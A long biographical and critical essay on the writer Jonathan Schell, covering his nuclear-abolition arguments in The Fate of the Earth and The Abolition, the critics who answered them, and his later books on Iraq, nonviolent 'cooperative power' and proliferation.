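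The philosopher Jeff McMahan tested this reasoning in *The End of the Future*, published in the London Review of Books in 1982. Schell wanted people to be born for their own sakes, since they would have plenty of chances to be glad of it. McMahan imagined that humanity could settle a second planet and double the number of future people. Failing to do so would keep about as many people out of existence as extinction would, so on Schell's reasoning it should be just as bad. McMahan doubted that Schell would accept this. Schell seemed to care that humanity should continue through time, but he had only partly explained why.

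The idea of the common world partly answers the objection, because the earth, unlike an empty planet, has thousands of years of inheritance to lose. But this reply makes extinction terrible mainly because of what it would destroy, and Schell had insisted that the unborn mattered in themselves.

### From possible to certain

Schell conceded that a nuclear war might never happen, that the two sides might not fire all their weapons if it did, that the global effects might be moderate, and that the natural world might withstand even extreme effects. He accepted these as good reasons to think extinction unlikely, but argued that they did not change what people ought to do. The risk might be a fraction, he reasoned, but the stake was infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". Possibility and certainty were very different to a scientist, but "morally they are the same". He concluded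 that people had to treat nuclear weapons as though they knew that using them would end the human species.

This is a claim about what would follow if somebody used the weapons. It does not assume that anybody will. (Elsewhere in the book Schell predicts that without disarmament a nuclear war "will occur", but he offers much less argument for that.)

This step put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep the weapons. They now had to show that the weapons could not cause extinction, which nobody in 1982 could do. In most policy debates uncertainty is a reason to wait, and by that standard a government could keep its arsenal until scientists proved that the ozone layer would fail. Governments also usually learn from their failures, but after extinction nobody would be left to learn.

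Treating the harm of extinction as infinite creates a problem, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity. A one-in-ten chance of extinction and a one-in-ten-billion chance then have the same expected harm. Any threat to the species, however far-fetched, would override everything else a society wanted to do. A treaty that cut the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would not reduce the expected harm. Disarmament might also carry some small risk of extinction, perhaps through a later war in which both sides hurriedly rearmed. The expected harm would then be infinite whether or not people disarmed, and the argument would give them no reason to prefer either course.

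In the rest of the book, however, Schell assumed that a smaller risk was better than a larger one. He imagined a clock showing how much time people could be sure of before a nuclear attack might kill them. In 1982 it stood at midnight. Taking the warheads off their launchers would move it back by the time needed to put them on again, and destroying them would move it back further. He also supported arms talks, which he compared to an aspirin for a patient who needs surgery.

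Schell's argument would have lost very little if he had called the stake enormous but finite. Suppose, for illustration, that war, full use of the arsenals, extreme effects and ecological collapse each had a one-in-five chance, given the one before. The chance of extinction would be one in 625. Given how many people might otherwise live, that is still an appalling risk, and clearly worse than one in ten billion. Senator Alan Cranston of California warned against the risk without calling the stake infinite. In a comment that the Global Governance Forum's *Jonathan Schell* quotes, he called extinction "an unprovable thesis, but we can't afford the experiment."

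The social scientist Brian Martin objected to the step on different grounds. In an unpublished 1983 paper, he complained that Schell repeatedly chose the worst interpretation of the evidence, and that he introduced worst cases as possibilities and then treated them as certain. Schell, however, had told his readers that he would do this and explained why.

### The Choice

In the last essay, Schell asks why governments run such a risk. He starts from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that war settles disputes because one side's strength eventually gives out. In a nuclear war, both countries would be destroyed while each still had missiles to fire. A conventional war between nuclear powers could not settle a dispute either, because the loser would still hold weapons that could reverse its defeat. Schell wrote that no two nuclear powers had ever fought even a conventional war,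 overlooking the Soviet and Chinese border clashes of 1969.

Governments had turned to deterrence instead. Schell gave the doctrine credit for starting from the fact that nobody could win, but he thought it contained "a monumental logical mistake". Each side threatens to retaliate to prevent a first strike. Once the strike has come, the threat has failed, the country is in ruins, and retaliation would serve no purpose and might drive humanity to extinction. Strategists knew about the problem. Herman Kahn suggested that leaders might resolve in advance to be irrational, and Thomas Schelling suggested that they might leave the decision partly to chance. Both ideas horrified Schell.

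McMahan thought the objection failed, and he was right. Deterrence only requires that an attacker fear retaliation, whether or not retaliating would be sensible, and Schell admits that survivors might retaliate out of revenge. The moral case against deterrence still stands, but it does not show that deterrence cannot work.

Schell's stronger argument was that governments kept nuclear weapons to protect national interests as well as to prevent nuclear war. If prevention had been their only aim, they could all have dismantled the weapons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter said in January 1980 that the United States would defend the Persian Gulf by "any means necessary", and the press soon reported a Pentagon study that considered using nuclear weapons if Soviet troops entered northern Iran. Schell wondered whether Carter, a devout Christian, would have risked human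 extinction for oil.

He therefore blamed the system of sovereign states, in which each country keeps the right to fight for its interests. He wanted countries to give up all their weapons and their sovereignty, and to create a political system that could settle their disputes. He argued that nuclear disarmament alone would not last, because a country losing a conventional war would build the bomb again. McMahan replied that a country with strong enough conventional defences might have no reason to. Schell said he had left the work of designing the new system, "those awesome, urgent tasks", to others.

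### Praise, scorn and the freeze

Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* listed *The Fate of the Earth* among the most talked-about books of the year before Knopf had published it, and counted some forty other books on nuclear issues due in 1982. In The New York Times Book Review, the sociologist Kai Erikson called it "a work of enormous force", though he thought it open to the charge of an "almost romantic simplicity". The broadcaster Walter Cronkite helped sales by calling it "one of the most important works of recent years". Max Lerner predicted in The New Republic that it would become "the classic statement of the emerging consciousness", a line reprinted in Stanford University Press' *The Fate of the Earth and The Abolition*. The book won the Los Angeles Times Book Prize and was nominated for a Pulitzer, a National Book Critics Circle Award and a National Book Award.

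*The Fate of the Earth* later lost standing among some critics. In 2000 the historian David Greenberg called it an "overwrought doomsday polemic" in Foreign Affairs. Michael Kinsley, writing in Slate about twenty years after publication, described "an overheated stew of the obvious and the idiotic" and suggested that it was the silliest book serious people had ever taken seriously. By then the Cold War had ended without a nuclear war, which made the alarm of 1982 easy to mock. But some of the complaints were old. McMahan, who admired the book's passion, had found the prose "tiresomely long-winded", and people who worked on nuclear policy had known most of the facts for years.

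Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin* quotes Bill McKibben, who had resigned from The New Yorker with Schell, as saying that *The Fate of the Earth* played "an outsized role in catalyzing" the nuclear freeze movement. The movement wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. But the campaign began before the book came out. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, wrote its founding appeal in 1980, and voters in parts of western Massachusetts backed a freeze that November. Schell noted in his opening pages that the public in Europe and the United States had recently begun to stir.

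Schell probably helped an existing campaign to grow. The huge disarmament rally in Central Park took place in June 1982, only weeks after the book came out, but people had many other reasons to support disarmament. McMahan gave Schell some of the credit and gave most of it to the Reagan administration, whose belligerence had frightened Americans. Dennis Wrong (1983), a sociologist, knew several people who said the book had converted them to immediate disarmament, but he suspected that they had long been inclined to it. Schell wanted far more than the campaign's proposed freeze, which would have left all fifty thousand warheads in place.

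The Global Governance Forum's profile reports that at a meeting in Moscow in 1993, two Russian guests said the Communist Party's Central Committee had ordered a translation of *The Fate of the Earth* in 1982 and circulated a hundred numbered, top-secret copies among senior officials. Both guests believed the book had helped to change minds about the arms race. The profile does not name them, and people at a gathering with the author are likely to be generous about his influence.

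### The Abolition

The most common complaint about *The Fate of the Earth* was that Schell had described the danger but offered no practical way out. He tried to offer one in *The Abolition*, which also ran in The New Yorker before Knopf published it in the spring of 1984. This time he wanted a plan that did not need a world government, because he wrote that the world showed "virtually no interest in founding" one.

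Leon Wieseltier (1985), in *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, set out the stages: the nuclear powers would freeze their arsenals, then agree to abolish them, and then build defences against nuclear attack. These defences could not cope with thousands of warheads, but they might cope with the few that a cheating country could hide.

Schell's new idea was that deterrence could survive without nuclear weapons. If the United States and the Soviet Union dismantled every warhead but kept the ability to make more, and one secretly began to rebuild, the other would find out and do the same. Both would soon be back where they started. A government that could foresee this would have no reason to cheat. John Clarke, a reader in the Bronx, described the scheme in a letter to The New York Review of Books in October 1984 and wrote that Schell hoped countries could rearm in about a month. Until they had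 rearmed, no false alarm or fit of temper could set off a nuclear war.

The main objection is that those weeks could become a race to rearm. In a crisis, each government would fear that the other had already started building. Whoever finished first, even with a handful of bombs, could threaten or destroy the other's factories, so the safest course would be to start early. Schell knew this logic well, and in 1982 had quoted Schelling on two opponents who each shoot because they expect the other to shoot first. His defences might reduce the danger, but a frightened government would also have to trust them during a crisis. The length of the delay is also a problem, because countries that can rearm very quickly have hardly disarmed, but slower rearmament lets a cheat gain more from a head start.

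Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to Britain's defence ministry, had reviewed the book that June in The New York Review of Books. He summed up its message as "agree to agree" and did not discuss weaponless deterrence, which provoked Clarke to write. Zuckerman replied that he had "no answer" to Schell's argument, but that the nuclear powers would never dismantle their weapons, partly because no country could rebuild them in a month. If he was right about the month, Schell's plan needed to allow more time for rebuilding and required much more trust. Governments did not want to disarm in 1984, as Zuckerman said, but Schell was trying to give them a reason to.

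The peace movement also had doubts. In *The Abolition*, a review for the Peace Calendar, Roy McFarlane (1984) objected that the plan continued the policy of deterrence. Schell was vulnerable to this objection because he also wrote in the book that his refusal to support even the threat of using nuclear weapons was "unconditional", and a promise to rebuild them if somebody cheats is hard to tell apart from such a threat.

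Wieseltier thought Schell owed his readers an apology for changing his mind about world government and deterrence without saying so. He had a strong case on world government. In *The Fate of the Earth* Schell had called nuclear disarmament with conventional arms left in place "thoroughly implausible", but two years later, in *The Abolition*, he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in a world of sovereign states. Schell's view of deterrence had changed less, since he had already written in 1982 that in a disarmed world "Knowledge is the deterrent". Wieseltier also pointed out that Ronald Reagan's officials wanted much the same measures as Schell: deep cuts, then missile defences and finally a world without nuclear weapons. He considered both Reagan and Schell dreamers, but gave Schell credit for putting disarmament before missile defences.

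Martin Sherwin, the historian who edited both books for the Library of America in 2020, rated *The Abolition* much higher. He thought Schell's thinking "underpinned" the calls for abolition made decades later by George Shultz, William Perry, Sam Nunn and Henry Kissinger, all former senior American officials or legislators. Sherwin does not say how Schell influenced them, and they could have adopted the same goal without him. Kissinger, for one, was thinking about nuclear weapons before he taught Schell.

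## Newsday, The Nation, teaching and the later books, 1987 to 2014

In 1987, the year he resigned from The New Yorker, Schell held a fellowship at Harvard's Institute of Politics. The Globalist's author page, *Jonathan Schell*, lists a Guggenheim Fellowship in 1989 and a MacArthur Foundation grant for writing on peace and security in 1989–90. From then on he combined newspaper and magazine columns with fellowships and university teaching.

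### Columnist and teacher

From 1990 to 1996 Schell wrote a biweekly column for Newsday, the Long Island daily, and its city edition, New York Newsday. He collected the later columns in *Writing in Time* (1997), which covers Bill Clinton's first campaign, first term and re-election. The Publishers Weekly review, which mistakenly calls the book *World Enough and Time*, picks out subjects ranging from George Bush's pardon of the Iran-Contra conspirators to Clinton's haircut on a runway at Los Angeles airport. Schell wrote in his introduction that he was struck by "how much sheer silliness was taken seriously".

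In *The Time of Illusion* Schell had blamed the White House for putting images before facts. In the columns he put more of the blame on voters. Americans complained that politicians were out of touch, but also that politicians did nothing without consulting a poll. Schell pointed out that these complaints could hardly both be true, and thought the second was closer to the truth. If politicians followed opinion too closely, the public shared responsibility for what they did. Kirkus Reviews admired the columns in *Writing in Time* but not the collection itself, which has nothing from the second half of 1994 or from 1995, when Schell was on leave. It therefore doesn't cover the 1994 election, in which the Republicans took both houses of Congress.

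Schell also taught at Princeton, Emory, New York University and Wesleyan, but the best account of his teaching comes from the New School in New York. In *Jonathan Schell Remembered* (Miller and Matynia, 2014), James Miller recalls a lunch in 1994 at which Schell complained that universities let veteran journalists teach only journalism. He wanted to teach nuclear arms and the prospects for American democracy, and the New School attracted him because Hannah Arendt had taught there. Miller hired him. Two Polish students remembered discussing Tocqueville, Benjamin Constant and Monica Lewinsky in his classes, and they published "Monica Dreyfus", an essay they had written for one of those classes.

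Schell resigned from the New School in the spring of 2001 as a matter of conscience. Bob Kerrey, a former senator, had just become its president when the press reported that a Navy squad under his command had killed unarmed villagers in the Mekong Delta in 1969. Kerrey admitted the deaths but denied one squad member's claim that the men had rounded the villagers up and shot them. Schell had been gentler about the pilots he flew with in 1967. He returned to the New School in 2009 to give the keynote address at a conference.

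By then he worked mainly for The Nation, the left-wing weekly. Its sister organisation, The Nation Institute, made him a fellow in 1998, and some accounts say he became the magazine's peace and disarmament correspondent the same year. Katrina vanden Heuvel, the editor, wrote in The Nation's *Remembering Jonathan Schell* that he had held the post for "nearly two decades", which suggests that he started slightly earlier or that she rounded up. He spent the autumn of 2002 at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, where he planned to study the changing role of the American political system (Harvard Gazette, 2002). From 2003 he taught at Yale, first in the law school and later in the college, where he gave a course on the nuclear dilemma.

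### The Gift of Time

Early in 1998 The Nation gave an entire issue to Schell's case for abolition, which he expanded into a book the same year. Much of the book consists of interviews with people who had once run the nuclear arsenals and were harder to call naive than Schell was. They included Mikhail Gorbachev; General Lee Butler, the last head of the American Strategic Air Command; and Robert McNamara, who in 1967 had sent Schell's Vietnam manuscript to Saigon to be checked.

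In *The Gift of Time*, Schell (1998) began with the reason governments had given for keeping nuclear weapons. They had argued that disarmament was impossible because it required inspections, which the closed Soviet society would never allow. The doctrine of deterrence gave them a second reason, that the weapons kept the peace and nobody should want to give them up. The Soviet collapse removed the first reason, along with the quarrel that had led both sides to build their arsenals. Schell compared the West's response to that of somebody who wins $50 million in a lottery and decides to redecorate the living room. About 35,000 warheads remained, and in late 1997 the Clinton administration confirmed a new directive that kept nuclear weapons as the cornerstone of American security for "the indefinite future".

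He also thought the chance would not last. If the United States kept its weapons when it had no great enemy, it could not explain why India, Iran or anyone else should do without them. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear bombs that May.

Schell saw that people had wanted abolition when it was impossible and had stopped worrying now that it was possible. In *A New Opportunity to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, 1999), he told the Canadian sociologist Metta Spencer that polls showed 87 per cent support for abolition, but he did not trust the figure because people held the opinion weakly. He hoped that a movement could run on hope instead of fear, though he admitted that this was "an unproven proposition". He planned to take a one-line resolution to every parent-teacher association, trade union and society of veterinarians in the country, but no mass movement appeared.

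He also gave Spencer a new answer to the old question of what would happen if every country disarmed and one then revealed ten hidden bombs. He said a nuclear monopoly was worth much less than people assumed, since the United States, the Soviet Union and China had all lost wars against small countries that had no bomb. This is a good point about bullying, but it is not fully reassuring, because those powers could accept defeat and other nuclear states were watching them. The United States used the bomb twice in 1945, when no other country had it.

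The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis took the proposal seriously. In *Why the hawks started worrying and learned to hate the Bomb*, he credited the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev briefly discussed getting rid of all their nuclear weapons, with making abolition a mainstream idea. Schell returned to the subject in *The Unfinished Twentieth Century*, a short book that Verso published in August 2001. He argued that policies of extermination had been the century's distinguishing feature, and that the world would have to choose between abolishing nuclear weapons and letting them spread everywhere.

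### Ground zero and Iraq

Schell lived a few blocks from the World Trade Center. Within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, he began a column for The Nation called "Letter From Ground Zero". He chose the name because "ground zero" originally meant the point beneath a nuclear explosion, and he feared that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon next.

Schell wrote the columns under pressure, and he was not always right. On 1 November he wrote that hawks and doves agreed the war in Afghanistan was going badly. Three weeks later, after the Taliban had collapsed in most of the country, he wrote that the event seemed designed to teach pundits humility.

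He did better on Iraq. In October 2002 he wrote the unsigned open letter on the cover of The Nation that urged members of Congress to vote against the war, and in February 2003 he published a long essay, "The Case Against the War". Just before the invasion, an interviewer from Publishers Weekly asked what he would do about Saddam Hussein instead, and Schell called for "inspections galore, inspections forever". If they failed, he said, the United States should contain Saddam as it had contained Stalin, who was far worse. Schell had weakened his own case by repeating the common but mistaken claim that Iraq expelled the United Nations inspectors in 1998. Iraq had been obstructing their work, but the UN withdrew them shortly before American and British aircraft bombed the country.

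His main prediction before the war was that the Americans could overthrow the Iraqi government but could not install one that Iraqis would accept. By the autumn of 2003 this was already looking right. He was too hopeful about the antiwar movement. After about ten million people demonstrated around the world on 15 February 2003, he wrote that history might record the day as the birth of global democracy, but the invasion went ahead five weeks later.

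*A Hole in the World* (2004) collects the columns up to March 2004. Kirkus Reviews valued it mostly as a record of what other commentators had said about Iraqi weapons. Schell later said that nobody in the mainstream media seemed in a hurry to hire the people who had been right.

### The Unconquerable World

Schell had been working for more than a decade on *The Unconquerable World*, the book that explains why he was so confident about Iraq. It came out in the spring of 2003, during the invasion.

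It began with a puzzle from Vietnam, where he had watched the Americans win nearly every battle and lose the war. The second half of the puzzle came from Poland. In the early 1970s he got to know Jan and Irena Gross, whom the Communist government had driven out in 1968 and who were sending parcels to old school friends who still opposed the regime. In *How Empires Fall (Including the American One)*, a 2012 interview in The Nation, Schell said the parcels held crackers, cheese and banned literature, and that sending them had seemed to him "noble futility". Then the friends' names began to appear in the newspapers. Adam Michnik and Jacek Kuroń had become leaders of the opposition that led to Solidarity, the independent trade union, which had about ten million members at its height. In 1985 Irena Gross asked Schell to introduce Michnik's *Letters from Prison*, which gave him his first chance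 to write about popular movements in general.

Both empires had far more force than their opponents, and both failed. Schell's explanation has two parts, one about armies and the other about people.

The first concerns what he called the war system. Following Clausewitz, he held that a war between equals tends to escalate until one side is helpless, so every government must prepare for the worst and no dispute is too small to matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Amid turmoil, optimism for an era of peace* recounts his example of Fashoda in 1898, when fewer than two hundred French soldiers in a Sudanese swamp brought Britain and France to the edge of war. Nuclear weapons took escalation to its limit and made this system unworkable because, as he had argued in *The Fate of the Earth*, great powers could no longer settle anything by fighting each other.

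Meanwhile, poor countries had found a way to beat rich ones. In what Schell called people's war, as Mao and the Vietnamese Communists fought it, guerrillas organised the population politically and refused to accept defeat. This worked, but it turned villagers into targets and often left a one-party state behind. Schell told Boynton that he had admired the courage of the Vietnamese resistance but not the system it meant to establish. His admiration for the Poles, who had resisted without guns, was "unreserved".

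Schell told Boynton he thought nuclear paralysis might have given Poland's slow resistance time to work. But Gandhi had started long before the bomb, and Schell said he did not understand why force had lost its deciding role in two such different ways in the same century.

### Cooperative power

The second part of the answer starts from Arendt, whom Schell had known in New York. Arendt thought violence and power were opposites, whereas most political thinkers treat violence as the ultimate form of power. In her view, power appears when people act together, and violence destroys it. A ruler needs soldiers who obey, officials who turn up for work and citizens who pay taxes. If enough of them stop, he can shoot some of them, but he usually loses even more consent by doing so.

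Schell dated the deliberate use of this idea to a meeting Gandhi led at the Empire Theatre in Johannesburg on 11 September 1906. Gandhi called it *satyagraha*, roughly "truth-action". Schell disliked "nonviolence" as a translation because it describes only what people refrain from doing. He told a bookshop audience in Chicago that he had struggled to find an English term and had settled on "cooperative power", according to Fredsakademiet's *Schell, Jonathan*. Constructive action mattered to him as much as refusal. Eastern European dissidents, for example, set up their own lectures, publications and aid for the regime's victims instead of attacking the government directly.

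In *Nonviolence* (2003), The Globalist's extract from the book, Schell calls cooperative power "mighty on the defensive, feeble on the offensive", because it weakens with distance from home. He thought it fatal to empires because people can use it to make their country ungovernable for a foreign army, though they can't use it to conquer another country.

The book applies the idea to the great revolutions. Schell found that revolutionaries took power with little bloodshed, contrary to the common view, and that the worst violence came afterward. In Petrograd in 1917 the Bolsheviks had already won over the garrison, so hardly anyone defended the Winter Palace. He liked the joke that more people died in the filming of its capture than in the capture itself. In Paris in 1789 the government's soldiers joined the crowd. The mass killing came later, in the Terror and the Red Terror, when the new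 rulers fought over what to build. Schell made similar arguments about England in 1688 and America, where he agreed with John Adams that the revolution was over in people's minds before the war began.

He overstated this in places. He told The Nation that there was "almost no violence at all" in the first stage of the French Revolution, yet nearly a hundred of the attackers died at the Bastille. His broader point holds, since far more people died in the Terror and the defection of the troops mattered more than the assault. But if a nearly bloodless rising can produce Lenin's government, the way people take power does not determine what they do with it. Schell said somebody ought to study why some peaceful revolutions produced gentle governments and others did not. He pointed to Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, where the strongest nonviolent movements had produced the firmest democracies.

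### The hard cases

Boynton asked about Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army crushed a peaceful movement in 1989. New York Press' *Jonathan Schell and the case for cooperation* had already criticized the book for leaving it out. Schell answered that popular movements succeed far more often against foreign rulers than against home-grown ones. His answer fits China and Vietnam, but it fits the rest of the book less well. In These Times' *Who's Got the Power* lists the fall of governments in Portugal, Chile, the Philippines and Indonesia among his hopeful models, and all of those governments were domestic, as were the old regimes in France and Russia.

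A simpler explanation is that the outcome depends heavily on whether rulers are willing to order their soldiers to shoot and whether the soldiers will obey. Soviet tanks crushed Hungary's uprising in 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. In 1989 Gorbachev did not send tanks, and both countries became free. Schell called Gorbachev's restraint "a great moral and intellectual puzzle". He could fairly reply that decades of popular resistance had helped persuade Soviet leaders that force was useless. Even so, a movement that can succeed only if a ruler shows such restraint cannot count on success.

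On Yugoslavia, Boynton suggested that the same popular energy could turn into murderous nationalism. Schell agreed, and added that he had been dismayed to discover that Hitler, before 1933, had used some of the democrats' techniques, such as building parallel institutions outside the state. Schell had written in the book that cooperative power could not serve just any end, but his own example shows that at least its methods can.

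In an interview with a Buddhist magazine (McLeod, 2003, *Jonathan Schell on the Choice We Face*), Schell said that writing the book had forced him to admit he was not a pacifist, since he would in all likelihood have supported fighting Hitler. But he thought that people who reasoned from 1939 to the present overlooked that a Hitler today would have nuclear weapons, so nobody could destroy his regime by war without risking everything. He told Publishers Weekly that he could not see how a revolution of any kind, violent or not, would have succeeded against Hitler or Stalin.

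A harder problem for Schell's argument is that nuclear weapons seem worth keeping if they have made war between great powers almost unthinkable. When Boynton raised this with him, Schell conceded that deterrence had "a solid core of truth", a more favourable judgement than he had given in 1982. He still thought it a terrible bargain, because it committed civilised countries to carrying out genocide in some circumstances and would one day fail. That is a serious reply, but he still has to explain what would restrain the great powers once the weapons had gone, which the book covers less thoroughly.

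His programme included disarmament, a league of democracies and new forms of shared sovereignty modelled on the European Union and Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement. He expected people to act at many levels on common principles, without a master plan, much as programmers build open software. Richard Falk, an international lawyer, admired *The Unconquerable World* enormously but saw no way to get from the America of 2003 to what it proposed, and called it a moral tract "devoid of a politics" (Falk, 2003). David Moberg objected in *In These Times* that changing the international order requires friendly governments as well as crowds, and that toppling a dictator is poor practice for that. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer doubted that proving war irrational would do much to end it, since people had never fought for wholly rational reasons.

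### The Seventh Decade

Schell's last completed book, *The Seventh Decade* (2007), returned to nuclear weapons. For half a century the United States had mostly opposed their spread through treaties and diplomacy. George W. Bush adopted a policy of stopping it by force, and Schell regarded the Iraq war as its first application. He thought the policy rested on a double standard, with some countries treating the bomb as indispensable while threatening war on others for wanting it. It also gave countries a reason to get the bomb, since the United States invaded Iraq, which had none, and left alone North Korea, which tested one in 2006.

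Schell had long believed that proliferation could not be stopped unless the nuclear powers disarmed. Yet by his own figures, the world's nuclear arsenals shrank by almost a third between 1982 and 1998, and India and Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons. He could answer that a country that keeps thousands of warheads does not set an example for others. But India and Pakistan were also worried about each other, and American disarmament would not have changed that.

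In The New York Times Book Review, Martin Walker found little that was new in the book but thought it would "scare the pants off most readers". In November 2008, just after Barack Obama's election, Schell told Scoop's *IV* that there was no sign yet that Obama would make abolition a serious aim. Five months later, in Prague, Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. The treaty he signed with Russia in 2010 still allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

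### Occupy and the last years

*The Unconquerable World* had received some very good reviews but then attracted little attention. Schell had begun to wonder whether the history it told was over. So many nonviolent movements had fought empires that he thought such movements might have ended when the empires did.

In early 2011 crowds brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, and that September protesters against inequality camped in Zuccotti Park, near Wall Street. Readers went back to the book, which The Nation's *What Jonathan Schell Taught Us About the Power of Nonviolence* describes as a "key text" for many activists. Schell did not claim to have foreseen any of these events. He said that grievances such as corruption and food prices could go on for decades without anybody acting, and that the sudden change of will might have no discoverable cause. In January 2012 he warned that such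 movements could fail, and named Syria, which was already sliding into civil war. In July 2013 the Egyptian army took power again.

Elzbieta Matynia, who ran seminars at the New School for Occupy protesters, never saw Schell happier. He chaired one seminar with Michnik and another with Japanese anti-nuclear campaigners who had pitched their tents in the park. Schell had studied in Japan, and Michnik and Vietnam had each inspired half of his best late book. In 2003 he described most of his writing as "one long development" that began with "the tremendous shock" of his first trip to Vietnam.

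His late articles for The Nation, listed on the magazine's author page, *Jonathan Schell*, covered Iran, government surveillance and what he saw as an authoritarian turn in the Republican Party. In September 2013 he asked whether Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who had leaked American secrets, were dissidents in the Eastern European sense.

He spent much of his remaining time on a book about climate change, provisionally called *The Human Shadow*. In 2006 he had told Boynton that climate change and the nuclear danger were linked because neither required fanatics. He said that ordinary life would ruin the planet, and that respectable governments treated nuclear arsenals like household appliances. He became too ill to finish the book, and the fragments he left are too few to reconstruct its argument.

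Schell died at home in Brooklyn on 25 March 2014, aged seventy, of a cancer that arose from a blood disorder. Exposure to Agent Orange, the herbicide American aircraft sprayed over Vietnam, may have caused the disorder. In 2016 his old institute, now called Type Media Center, set up an annual lecture in his memory, which it describes in *On the Fate of the Earth*. Bill McKibben, who had walked out of The New Yorker with him, gave the first lecture, on the climate. In 2020 the Library of America put *The Unconquerable World* in one volume with *The Fate of the Earth* and *The Abolition*, and in 2024 New York Review Books reissued *The Village of Ben Suc* with an introduction by Wallace Shawn.
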